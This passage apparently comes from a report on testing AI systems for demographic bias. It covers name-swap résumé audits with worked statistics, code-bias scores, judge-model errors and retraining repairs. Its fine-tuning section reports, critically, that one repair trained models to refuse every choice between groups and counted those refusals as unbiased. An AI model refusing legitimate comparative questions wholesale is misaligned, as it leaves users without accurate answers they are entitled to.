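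The averages also hide differences between models and between individual answers. One kind of introduction lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 52.2% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 49.1% to 56.9%, so rewording does not always make models worse. Swapping the groups had no significant effect on any model's total, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 64.4% in either order. Yet Salimian and colleagues give an example in which that model stayed neutral in one order and picked a group in the other. Changes in opposite directions presumably cancelled out. Because a metamorphic relation is a rule about pairs, the share of pairs whose answers disagree would be a more direct measure.

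A relation is also useful only to the extent that its rewordings preserve meaning. Salimian and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, which was not one of the six models, to check this. In a sample of 534 rewordings that they reviewed by hand, it had rejected 41, most of which reversed a property. Some of the rewordings it accepted are debatable, such as an introduction that asks the model to assume both groups are in identical circumstances, which arguably changes the question.

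### Questions that another model writes

Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* that templates and multiple-choice tests look nothing like real use, and that many evaluations penalize a model for mentioning a stereotype even when it does so to reject it. They instead have one language model write realistic requests and improve them based on how a second model answers.

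In one test question, a co-founder about to negotiate with two partners asks for an email proposing a fair split of the company's shares. The two versions differ only in the founder's gender. Grok 4 proposed 40% and final authority over key decisions for the man, but an equal split of 33% each and a role built around teamwork and investor relations for the woman. A template about CEOs and cleaners would not have uncovered this difference, and neither answer looks biased unless a tester compares the two.

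The search begins with a few handwritten questions. The target model answers each version three times, which reduces the risk of mistaking random variation for bias, and a judge model reads all the answers together. It scores the strength of the bias ($B$, from 1 to 5), how relevant the attribute is to the question ($R$, 1 to 5), how openly the answers acknowledge the bias ($A$, 1 to 5), and whether the difference comes from a refusal ($F$, 0 to 1). These combine into a single fitness score:

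$$\text{fitness} = B \times \frac{6-R}{5} \times \frac{6-A}{5} \times \left(1 - \frac{F}{2}\right)$$

If the judge gives a bias score of 4, the attribute is irrelevant ($R = 1$), and the answers neither acknowledge the bias ($A = 1$) nor include a refusal, the fitness is 4. If the model discusses the stereotype openly ($A = 4$), the fitness drops to 1.6, just below the 1.8 that a question needs to survive. The relevance score keeps differences that ought to exist, such as those between medical advice for men and women, from counting as bias. After each round, the program devotes more questions to topics that produced high scores and tries some new topics. The writing model then refines or replaces the weaker questions.

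Staab and colleagues ran this search against six smaller models, removed poor questions by hand and kept 407 on sex, race and religion. They then put these questions to nine stronger models from 2025. On the sex questions, average bias scores ranged from 1.41 for GPT-5 to 1.95 for Qwen3-235B, where 1 means no bias. More than 65% of those questions drew a biased answer from at least one model. That figure is a better measure of the questions than of any one model, because each question was put to all nine.

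They also replaced the explicit words with names that imply the group, and average fitness fell by about 40%. The models may respond less to an implied group than to a stated one, or they may not have associated the names with the intended groups. Like directed searches on records, neither version measures how often bias occurs in ordinary use.

### A name-swap test, step by step

Résumé screening is the most common subject of name-swap tests. The following example uses invented numbers to show the full arithmetic.

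A tester takes one résumé for a bookkeeping job and makes 12 copies that differ only in the name. Six names are common among White Americans and six among Black Americans, with three women's and three men's names in each group. The model sees one copy at a time, in a fresh conversation, and has to return a rating from 1 to 5. Because its ratings vary, the tester sends each copy 20 times, for a total of 240 requests. These are the average ratings:

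| White-associated name | Rating | Black-associated name | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 3.60 | Lakisha | 3.75 |
| Anne | 3.75 | Aisha | 3.60 |
| Jill | 3.45 | Ebony | 3.85 |
| Greg | 3.70 | Jamal | 3.55 |
| Brad | 3.55 | Darnell | 3.80 |
| Todd | 3.55 | Tyrone | 3.65 |
| **Average** | **3.60** | **Average** | **3.70** |

The difference is 0.10 points in favour of the Black-associated names. To find its margin of error, the tester measures how much the averages vary among names within each group. The variances are 0.012 and 0.014, so the standard error is

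$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.012}{6} + \frac{0.014}{6}} \approx 0.066$$

With only six names in each group, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96. The margin is therefore about 0.15, and the confidence interval runs from −0.05 to +0.25. The result is consistent with a small disadvantage for the Black-associated names, no difference, or an advantage of up to a quarter of a point.

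If the model's ratings are a mixture of 3s and 4s, chance alone would make averages of 20 ratings vary about as much as these do. Running 200 repeats per name could then shrink the margin to about 0.04, but only if the names within a group are interchangeable. If the model consistently rates Anne higher than Jill, and such differences between names have a standard deviation of 0.1, the margin can never fall below 0.13 with 12 names, however many repeats the tester runs. A tester who treated every rating as independent would miss these differences and could report a tiny margin around a result that came from one or two names with unusual ratings.

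Repeating a prompt adds almost no information at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Greater precision then has to come from testing more names and résumés. More résumés are needed anyway, because a result for one bookkeeper is little evidence of how the model treats nurses or weaker candidates.

### What résumé studies have found

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) ran nearly the same test at temperature zero, with 12 résumés, 40 names and five models in use in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model also decided whether to shortlist each applicant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used only yes-or-no decisions, but far more of them. It matched invented applicants to 6,006 real job postings, which gave 24,024 pairs of applicants for each of 14 models. In the table, positive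 differences favour Black-associated names.

| Test | Output | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, one résumé | Rating, 1 to 5 | +0.10 | −0.05 to +0.25 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models | Rating, 1 to 5 | +0.047 | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Vohra and Ravikiran, five models | Shortlisted | −0.2 points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo (2023) | Phone screen | −2.12 points | −2.43 to −1.82 |
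| Gao and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B (2026) | Phone screen | +1.04 points | +0.73 to +1.32 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Phone screen | +0.14 points | −0.21 to +0.48 |

The invented test has an interval more than three times as wide as Vohra and Ravikiran's, so the test could not have detected an effect as small as theirs. Their interval for ratings only just excludes zero, and this was one of 36 planned comparisons. About two of the 36 would look significant by chance, and none was significant after correcting for this. The data do rule out an average rating advantage above 0.084 points, which is more informative than saying the test found nothing.

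In Gao and colleagues' design, only pairs with different decisions carry information about the gap. If $b$ pairs favour the White-associated name and $c$ favour the other, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, and a $\chi^2$ above 3.84 is significant at the usual level. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, so the gap was 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 points, and $\chi^2$ was about 186. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in the other direction, of up to 3.01 points. Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models, but only one of the 14 models dates from 2023.

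GPT-5.4-mini gave different decisions in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4% of the total, when only the applicant's name changed. These split almost evenly, with 871 one way and 904 the other, so the model looks fair when judged by group rates ($\chi^2$ = 0.6). Race may not be the reason for the different decisions, since some might also flip between two White-associated names. A control group of such pairs would show how many.

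The gaps are mostly small by the standard of the four-fifths rule. The largest racial gap, for Llama 3.1 8B, corresponds to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The exception is the gap between men and women for Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. It advanced 25% of applicants but favoured women by 5.80 percentage points, which gives men an impact ratio of about 0.79.

Both studies tested Qwen3.5-397B, but only Gao and colleagues found a clear preference. This may be because the studies used different applicants, prompts and job postings. Another possible reason is that a name can change the decision only for a borderline candidate, and few of Vohra and Ravikiran's 12 résumés may have been borderline.

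The choice of output can even reverse the direction of the measured bias. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini gave men $899 more on average, although Gao and colleagues found that it advanced women more often. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Keita and colleagues changed pronouns and descriptive words along with the names, so a man's version might say "decisive" where the woman's said "empathetic". When they separated these cues on 300 résumés, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect.

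Evidence from outside the United States is also mixed. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes one Indian study in which models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often, and another in which swapping names in interview transcripts made no significant difference.

Testers can avoid some false results by making every name appear on every résumé equally often, which is easy to get wrong. In one side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions and seemed to find a penalty of 0.32 points for Black-associated names. Those names had appeared on weaker résumés, and the penalty shrank to 0.01 points among comparable résumés.

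Showing one résumé at a time is also safer. When the models ranked four résumés that differed only in name, they returned a tie every time, as they did when only a hobby differed. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they described 89% of these side-by-side sets as tests of fairness or bias, but none of the single résumés.

Finally, the model has to associate the name with the group the tester intends. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each version. The models correctly identified Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time, but White versions only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. In that study, at least, comparing Black with White applicants was closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of unknown race.

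### Testing the code that models write

Programmers also ask language models to write software that makes decisions about people. Here testing becomes easier again, because the finished program usually takes a row of a table as input and the tester can run it on pairs of records. This invented function decides whether someone is a good credit risk:

```
def good_credit(sex, savings, months):
    points = 0
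    if savings == "high": points += 2
    if months <= 24:      points += 1
    if sex == "male":     points += 1
    return points >= 3
```

Sex changes the result only for people with high savings who want to borrow for more than 24 months. People with high savings who want a shorter loan pass regardless of sex, and people without high savings always fail.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Chen, Tang and Storer (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini to write 100 such functions for each task and prompt. They ran every function on real datasets, changed the protected attribute in each record, and called a function biased if the result changed for more than 10% of people. The invented function would count as biased if 12% of the records combined high savings with a long loan, but not if 8% did. Chen, Tang and Storer acknowledge that the 10% limit is a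 judgment call. The *code bias score* is the share of functions over the limit.

When the prompt told GPT-4o to use every available attribute, 62% of its credit functions were biased by sex. When it could choose the attributes itself, 21% were. When it could choose the attributes for functions that predict income, 78% of those functions were biased by sex, 99% by age and none by race. Gemini's results were similar.

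Small changes to the prompt had large effects. In one variant, GPT-4o listed the information it would want before seeing the attributes in the dataset. For functions that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, this raised the score for race from 7% to 80%. In another variant, the prompt named the protected attribute and explained the term, and every score fell to zero. That is encouraging for programmers who mention the attribute, but the test would not detect a function that relied on a proxy for it.

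Short functions may also be too easy a test. In *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to write simple if-statements like those above and code that trains a new model on past data. Sensitive attributes appeared among the inputs in about 59% of cases for the if-statements and 88% for the training code. The models were selective about what they included. For example, Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes in its training code but only 11.0% of deliberately irrelevant ones, such as favourite colour. Bui and colleagues count whether an attribute is among the inputs, whereas the code bias score of Chen, Tang and Storer counts whether changing it alters people's results, so their percentages are not comparable. To find out whether the training code leads to unequal decisions, a tester would have to run it and test the resulting model.

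## Deciding whether a failed test shows real bias

A failed test shows only that two outputs differ, which can happen without unfair treatment. The test may describe an applicant who could not exist, the name may signal class as well as race, or the model may have answered differently the second time by chance. Testers can check for each of these before concluding that a failure shows bias. The row on proxies covers the opposite mistake, in which a biased system passes.

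| Possible problem | Sign that it is present | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic applicant | No actual record looks similar | Generate realistic records or use actual ones |
| Linked field left unchanged | The swap creates a contradiction, such as a female "husband" | Change the linked field too and rerun |
| Proxy | Swaps change nothing, but group rates differ | Let the linked inputs change with the attribute |
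| Name signals class or age | Names within one racial group get different results | Vary race and class separately, and try other cues |
| Random variation | Identical prompts get different answers | Repeat each prompt and measure the variation |
| Too many comparisons | About 5% of comparisons fail at the 5% level | Correct for the number of comparisons |
| Judge error | People who read the same answers disagree with the judge | Hide the group from the judge and check a sample by hand |

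### Applicants who could not exist

Search tools such as ADF can generate test cases that describe implausible people. *Latent Imitator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan approved for a 10-year-old. If a lender has no child applicants, its model harms nobody by treating 10-year-old boys and girls differently.

Their method generates more realistic applicants with a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One turns a list of random numbers into an invented record, and the other tries to tell invented records from actual ones. After training, the first network produces fairly plausible people. The search then has four steps:

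1. Generate a million records and run each through the model under test.
2. Keep the records that the model decides with high confidence. Among the lists of random numbers behind them, fit a straight boundary between approvals and rejections.
3. Move each list onto that boundary in one step, and take one more point on either side, because the model's actual boundary is not straight.
4. Turn the points back into records, change the protected attribute, and see whether the decision changes.

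The third step is short arithmetic. If the boundary is $w \cdot z + b = 0$ and $w$ has length 1, then

$$z_0 = z - (w \cdot z + b)\,w$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$, $b = -1$ and a starting point of $(3, 4)$, the expression in brackets is 4, so the point moves to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two extra points lie 0.3 away, at $(0.78, 1.04)$ and $(0.42, 0.56)$.

Xiao and colleagues scored the realism of generated test cases by comparing each column, and each pair of columns, with the original data. On census records with sex as the protected attribute, Latent Imitator scored 81%, ADF 64% and ExpGA 41%. A high score doesn't guarantee that a test case describes a person who could exist, because three values can be plausible in pairs but impossible in combination.

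### Linked fields and proxies

Changing only the sex in a realistic record can make the record unrealistic. The census data include each person's role in the household, so a husband becomes a female "husband". In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) describe a cleaner working 80 hours a week whose predicted income flipped from high to low after this change. When they also changed "husband" to "wife", the model predicted a high income for both versions.

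They corrected the linked fields by hand in 100 randomly chosen test cases. The simple swap had wrongly flagged 20.4% of the cases that were not discriminatory after correction and missed 27.5% of those that were. These rates imply 10 errors among 49 cases and 14 among 51. This test covered one model on one dataset, but both kinds of error were common.

The method in *Fairness Invariants* (2026) updates dependent fields during the swap, but someone still has to decide which fields depend on sex. When Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to build realistic counterparts, the students disagreed on points such as whether a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife.

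Proxies can hide bias from a test. Changing only the race field leaves the applicant's postcode and school as they were, so a lending system that doesn't use the race field passes every swap, even if it rejects everyone from mostly Black postcodes. Removing names also leaves proxies in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research on nine open-weight models in which the prose of anonymized résumés still revealed applicants' identities.

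Ferrara proposes two checks. In the first, the tester trains a separate model to guess each applicant's protected attribute from a list of how much each input contributed to the decision. If the guesses are more accurate than chance, the system is reaching its decisions differently for the two groups. A legitimate input such as income could also produce that result, so in the second, the tester checks whether a ranking is still associated with race or sex after accounting for the relevant qualifications.

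### Names that signal more than race

Suppose a model rates applicants with wealthy-sounding names 3.8 and applicants with poorer-sounding names 3.5, whatever their race. A tester who compares wealthy-sounding White names with poorer-sounding Black names will report a racial gap of 0.3 points. Names also go in and out of fashion, so a badly chosen pair can suggest applicants who are a generation apart in age.

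This confusion is hard to remove. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked what race and class their test names suggested and found that the two were linked. They conclude that any gap is a response to everything the name conveys. The Chilean case study in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) controlled for class more carefully. It compared men and women using ten class-neutral names for each, then crossed sex with class to measure the effect of each separately.

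Control edits show whether the model is reacting to the name itself. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026) compares name swaps with harmless changes, such as replacing "dedicated" with "committed". If the harmless changes move the score just as much, the model is probably sensitive to wording in general. Testers should also try cues other than names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes work by Tonneau and colleagues, who found across 14.8 million prompts that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the measured bias.

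It makes little difference to an applicant called Lakisha whether the model marked her down for race or for class. The distinction matters mainly to those who have to identify the cause, such as courts and developers.

### Random variation

Testers can measure randomness directly by sending the identical prompt several times. If a model shortlists the same résumé 90% of the time, two identical requests will get different decisions in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. If a tester changes the name between the two requests and 18% of pairs disagree, that result is no evidence of bias.

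Comparisons among more than two groups are easy to misinterpret because chance differences are more likely. If the tester sends six versions of that résumé, one for each combination of race and sex, at least one decision will differ from the rest in 47% of cases even when there is no bias. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two.

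Morla and colleagues made this mistake in an early draft. They compared the spread across six groups with the difference between two identical runs, found a ratio of about 2.4, and read it as substantial bias. Nearly all of that ratio came from comparing six scores with two. In their later data, the same faulty comparison put 32 of 40 test settings above the noise level. A proper comparison with six repeated runs left ten, and in those ten the model varied so little between runs that the ratio was unreliable.

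They also used a test that doesn't depend on this ratio. They shuffled the group labels among the six versions of each résumé 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled group averages differed as much as the real ones. This test can detect a small preference that recurs across résumés, even when it is much smaller than the noise in any single score.

Tests still need to be repeated when the temperature is set to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used that setting for all five models, but two of the services still added randomness that the researchers could not control. The order of the options also affects results. When their models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same measure, although the difference between the two effects was within the margin of error. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026)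 deals with both problems by presenting the options in each order and reading the probability the model gives each option, instead of taking a single answer.

### False alarms among hundreds of comparisons

An audit covering 10 models, 10 occupations and 4 group contrasts makes 400 comparisons. At the 5% significance level, unbiased models would fail about 400 × 0.05 = 20 of them. If the comparisons are independent, the number of failures will usually be between 12 and 28. A report that listed only the failures could make these unbiased models look biased.

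The Benjamini-Hochberg correction controls the share of false alarms among the reported findings. Each comparison has a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no bias. The tester sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

where $k$ is its position in the list. That comparison and all those before it count as findings. With 400 comparisons, the limit is 0.000125 for the smallest p-value and rises by the same amount at each position.

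When there is no bias, the 20 or so p-values below 0.05 are spread fairly evenly between 0 and 0.05. The smallest is typically about 0.0025, or 20 times its limit, so the correction usually rejects them all. Now suppose that 30 comparisons fail and some of the biases are real:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000125 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.00070 | 0.001000 | Yes |
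| 9 | 0.00118 | 0.001125 | No |
| 10 | 0.00122 | 0.001250 | Yes |
| 11 | 0.00310 | 0.001375 | No |
| 30 | 0.04800 | 0.003750 | No |

If no later p-value meets its limit, the tester reports ten findings, including the ninth, because the tenth meets its limit. On average, no more than 5% of findings selected this way are false alarms. However, the tester does not report a real but weak bias with a p-value of 0.02.

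Morla and colleagues applied the correction to 34 tests, and four remained significant, all in hiring. In each of the four, names suggesting White men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The number of significant results depended on choices that a reader might not notice. Six tests remained significant under their original plan, which would have counted some overlapping data twice, and three did under a stricter correction that allows for any kind of dependence between tests.

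A deterministic program needs no such correction, because a changed decision cannot be due to chance.

### Mistakes by an automated judge

Systematic errors by a judge model can create a false gap between groups, while random errors mostly make real gaps harder to detect. Suppose a chatbot gives no biased answers, but the judge wrongly flags 6% of answers about one group and 3% of answers about another. With 1,000 answers for each group, z is about 3.2, so the tester would report a statistically significant bias in the chatbot when only the judge is biased.

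*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) shows that judge models make systematic errors. The judges had to pick the better of two answers, one correct and one wrong. A second model rewrote the wrong answer to add a superficially appealing feature, such as novelty, while trying to keep it wrong. If a judge then made more mistakes across the whole test set, that feature counted as one of its biases. The method found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small models, and the rewriting raised their error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average.

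Part of this effect comes from a preference for longer answers. On a second dataset, the rewriting raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. The shortening may also have removed some of the added appeal.

Lai and colleagues then built a harder test of 1,178 pairs. GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is a poor estimate of a typical error rate, because they kept only pairs that another model had already gotten wrong twice. The test also measured how well models recognize correct answers, not social bias.

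Judges that label social bias or hate speech vary widely in accuracy. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a judge agreed with a single human labeller on 98.8% of 720 answers, but the labels were simple ("privileged", "marginalized" or "equal") and the labeller was one of the researchers. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judges matched the majority of four people on 69% to 86% of judgments about gender bias in stories. The judge in *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) agreed with people on 87.6% of 900 new texts. It labelled 58 harmless texts as hateful and missed 19 hateful ones.

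Testers can check whether the judge makes more errors for one group than another by having people label a sample of answers from each group without seeing the judge's verdicts, then comparing the judge's error rates between groups. Running the judge twice does not reveal these errors, because it can repeat the same mistake. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that a judge gave the same stereotype label on 94% of repeated answers, but this measures consistency rather than accuracy. Replacing names with neutral placeholders before the judge reads the answers removes one source of unequal errors.

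### What the number of failures means

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) defines the goal of this kind of testing as finding as many discriminatory instances as possible. The total therefore depends heavily on the search method. Xiao and colleagues ran seven tools on the same neural network for up to an hour each, with race as the protected attribute. Symbolic generation found 2,893 instances, ADF found 11,827 and Latent Imitator found 132,018.

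The model was equally biased in both tests, but changing a person's race altered its prediction for 16.3% of the people in the original data and 7.1% of the randomly generated people. Testing on generated people can evidently make bias look smaller as well as larger.

Even the 16.3% is not a rate of harm, because it includes both people who would do better as a member of another race and people who would do worse. A prediction about income also harms nobody until someone acts on it. To estimate harm, a tester needs to know who actually applies, the direction of each change and its consequences.

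Finding no failures proves little unless the tester can show that the test would have caught a bias of a given size. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by planting known biases in their data on ranking emergency patients. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smaller gap ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so they could not distinguish it from zero. They wanted to rule out a published effect of only 0.067 places. For hiring, they could exclude a penalty of that size only after adding 12,000 ranked candidates, and for lending and medical triage they never could. Some biases also appear only in prompts with realistic detail, so a test without that detail would miss them at any sample size.

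### The dispute over changing one attribute

The argument for the simple swap starts with the legal test for causation. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described this test as a directive to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes", a passage quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). A paired test on software does this, so differences in income or education cannot explain a changed decision. It also avoids relying on a disputable theory of how race shapes people's lives.

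Critics reply that the "one thing" a tester tries to change can't be separated from the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, and that these social meanings make sex discrimination a distinctive wrong. On this view, a swap removes much of what the tester set out to study. Mossé and colleagues illustrate the objection with an applicant named Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black institution. If a tester changes his race to White and nothing else, his name and degree no longer mean what they did, so the tester has created an unusual White applicant rather than the same person with one detail altered.

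Mossé and colleagues think the causal test still works even if a tester can change race only by changing features that make it up, such as a name. They compare race to colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one because it is red, although nobody can change the object's redness without also changing its shade. They argue that race can cause a rejection in the same way. But the tester must say which features make up race, and others may dispute the list.

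Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, rejects the assumption, which both camps often make, that a causal effect has to hold everything else equal. A study can also measure a causal effect while letting other traits vary as they do between the groups in real life. Which approach a study takes can determine what it finds. In an experiment on Hispanic voters, Leavitt found no preference for Hispanic candidates when all other traits were equal, but a clear preference when those traits varied with ethnicity.

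Suppose a lender rejects everyone from certain postcodes, where 70% of Black applicants and 20% of White applicants live, and approves everyone else. Changing only an applicant's race has no effect on the decision. If the tester also draws a new postcode from applicants of the new race, the lender approves 30% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, a gap of 50 percentage points. If every other field varied with race too, the test would reproduce the gap in approval rates that group fairness measures report.

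A failed swap on the race field is therefore hard to attribute to anything other than bias. The critics' objection applies mainly to passes, so a company that reports a pass should also say which fields it held fixed. The lender could still argue that postcode predicts repayment, but it would have to justify a 50-point gap that the simple swap would not have revealed.

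## Using failed tests to reduce bias

A failed test gives developers an example of what the system should stop doing. They can retrain the model on corrected examples, change its instructions, edit its internal calculations or screen its inputs. Researchers report large gains from most published repairs, but they often measure those gains with tests much like the ones that guided the repair.

### Relabelling failures and retraining

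For a model that decides from records, the standard repair adds discriminatory instances to the training data. Huang and colleagues describe the version used with the gradient searches ADF and EIDIG:

1. Draw 5% of the generated instances at random.
2. Give each one a new label by majority vote among several models.
3. Add them to the original training data.
4. Train the model again on the combined data.

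The second step is difficult because invented applicants have no repayment history to show which decision was right. The invented lender rejected Ana at $40,000 and approved a man with the same record, and retraining needs one label for both versions. Other models can vote on the label, but models trained on the same past decisions may share the same bias. If most of them also reject Ana and approve the man, labelling each version by its own vote would teach the new model that bias. Giving both versions one label prevents this, though the label may still be wrong.

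Udeshi and colleagues leave the labels to the developer and concentrate on how many instances to add. Adding all of them would skew the training data toward the unusual applicants that the search tends to find. Their program first adds a batch equal to 1% to 2% of the training data, retrains the model, and estimates by random sampling what share of inputs is still discriminatory. If the share has fallen, it tries a batch of 2% to 4%, then 4% to 8%, and so on. It stops when a larger batch brings no improvement, and keeps the best model so far. If the first batch doesn't help, the program returns the original model, so bias may not fall, although Udeshi and colleagues call the reduction guaranteed.

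On the six income models, with sex as the protected attribute, retraining cut the share of discriminatory inputs by 43.2% on average. The largest cut, 94.4%, was for a decision tree for which only 0.48% of inputs were discriminatory before retraining. In the three models with the most discrimination, the share fell by 22% to 25%, and the random forest still treated men and women differently on 6.7% of random inputs.

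Zhang and colleagues reported a larger average cut of 57.2% for ADF in 2021. They measured the share of randomly sampled inputs that were discriminatory, before and after retraining six-layer networks:

| Data | Protected attribute | Before | After | Relative cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | Age | 10.88% | 2.26% | 79% |
| Census income | Race | 9.75% | 6.15% | 37% |
| Census income | Sex | 3.14% | 1.65% | 47% |
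| Bank marketing | Age | 4.60% | 1.19% | 74% |
| German credit | Age | 27.93% | 12.05% | 57% |
| German credit | Sex | 7.68% | 3.93% | 49% |

The 57.2% is the average of the last column. Retraining on instances from Aequitas and symbolic generation gave cuts of 45.1% and 49.1%, respectively, so ADF's instances were more useful, but by much less than the difference in instance counts would imply. After the repair, changing age still flipped about one in eight credit decisions.

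Zhang and colleagues report the networks' accuracy before retraining but not after. This omission matters most for the credit data, where ADF's main run found about 234,000 age-related instances. If the researchers drew their 5% sample from that run, they retrained the model on about 11,700 generated instances and 600 actual applicants.

### What retraining leaves behind

Fan and colleagues found that after retraining, more than 97% of the original discriminatory instances no longer produced unequal decisions, and accuracy barely changed. However, those instances came from a search of the old model. Retraining moves the line between approval and rejection, so different applicants may be near the new line, and the original instances may not reveal bias against them.

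*Fairness Invariants* reports less favorable results. On one benchmark network, retraining with ExpGA's instances reduced the number of discriminatory instances by 41%, from 26,647 to 15,687. The researchers then added a *guardrail*, a set of rules learned from the failures that rejects inputs in regions where the model tends to discriminate. This reduced the count to 4,191. But a guardrail also stops some applicants whom the model would have treated equally, and someone else has to decide their cases.

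Retraining a model to reduce failures can also make its worst case more severe. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) measures how many clearly different outcomes a single applicant can receive when only protected attributes change. Retrained models had fewer discriminatory instances and lost at most 2% in accuracy, but the highest number of outcomes for any one applicant often rose. Adding decision-tree rules to the original models, without retraining, was the best way to lower that number in 67% of cases.

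Retraining on more realistic instances may reduce accuracy less. Xiao and colleagues retrained models after adding instances generated by Latent Imitator, equal to 30% of the original dataset, and accuracy fell by less than 1% on average. Group fairness improved on almost every dataset, though not on the credit data.

Developers can also build individual fairness into training instead of repairing failures afterwards. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) describes a training method that certifies individual fairness and finds that the loss in accuracy can be small. The scope of the certificate matters, however. LCIFR, another method in the paper's comparison, guarantees fairness only locally. Its fairness score was 100% on the census data but 51.1% on law-school records, where ordinary training scored 25.6%.

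### When individual and group fairness move apart

A repair can remove every discriminatory instance but make group results less equal. If the lender with separate income cut-offs for men and women used a $40,000 cut-off for everyone, it would treat men and women with the same income the same way. But the women's impact ratio would fall from 1.0 to 0.67, because fewer women earn that much.

Researchers have more clearly documented the opposite trade-off, in which repairs designed for group fairness increase individual discrimination. In tests reported in *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022), three such repairs, which adjust a model's decisions after it has made them, increased individual discrimination by about 18% to 24% on average. One would expect this if the methods, like separate cut-offs, change some people's decisions because of their group.

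*Accurate Fairness* (2022) includes a possible case of a method for individual fairness making group fairness worse. The method, iFair, widened the gap in approval rates between groups from 5.4 to 9.1 percentage points and cut accuracy from 82.7% to 72.2%. The gap varied so much between runs that the widening could be chance, and iFair's score for treating similar people consistently also fell slightly. A second method improved both kinds of fairness and lost only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, so improving one kind does not have to worsen the other.

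### Fine-tuning on reworded questions

Developers can retrain a language model in much the same way by *fine-tuning* it, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. Salimian and colleagues took 385 BiasAsker questions that were separate from their test questions and added six rewordings of each, for a total of 2,695. They paired every yes-or-no question with the answer "No.", every choice between groups with "I can't answer that." and every "why" question with "It's not fair to say that." To preserve the models' general abilities, they mixed in 2,695 ordinary factual questions with correct answers.

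They also tried a cheaper repair, which put seven example answers in the prompt and left the model itself unchanged. The table gives the share of answers without bias, and accuracy on ordinary questions before and after fine-tuning:

| Model | Original | Examples in prompt | Fine-tuned | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 40.8% | 88.9% | 54.3% to 53.5% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 76.0% | 68.8% | 88.8% | 53.2% to 52.6% |
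| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 54.9% | 61.0% | 87.6% | 45.8% to 44.4% |

LLaMA 3.1 8B's rate of safe responses rose from 54.7% to over 88.9%. Salimian and colleagues summarize this as the result across models, but the figures come from that model alone. Its gains also varied by group. It reached 98.2% on questions about race but only 61.0% on questions about age, up from 15.6%.

The larger problem is that refusals count as unbiased, as they did in BiasAsker, and the training taught the models to refuse every choice between groups. A fine-tuned model might also answer "No" when asked whether women live longer than men, although on average they do. The ordinary questions would not reveal this mistake because they don't compare social groups.

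The test questions used the same three sentence templates and the same six kinds of rewording as the training questions. The results therefore show only that the training carries over to new combinations of groups and stereotypes. The experiment did not test whether it carries over to a request for a reference letter or a share split between co-founders.

### Repairing generated code

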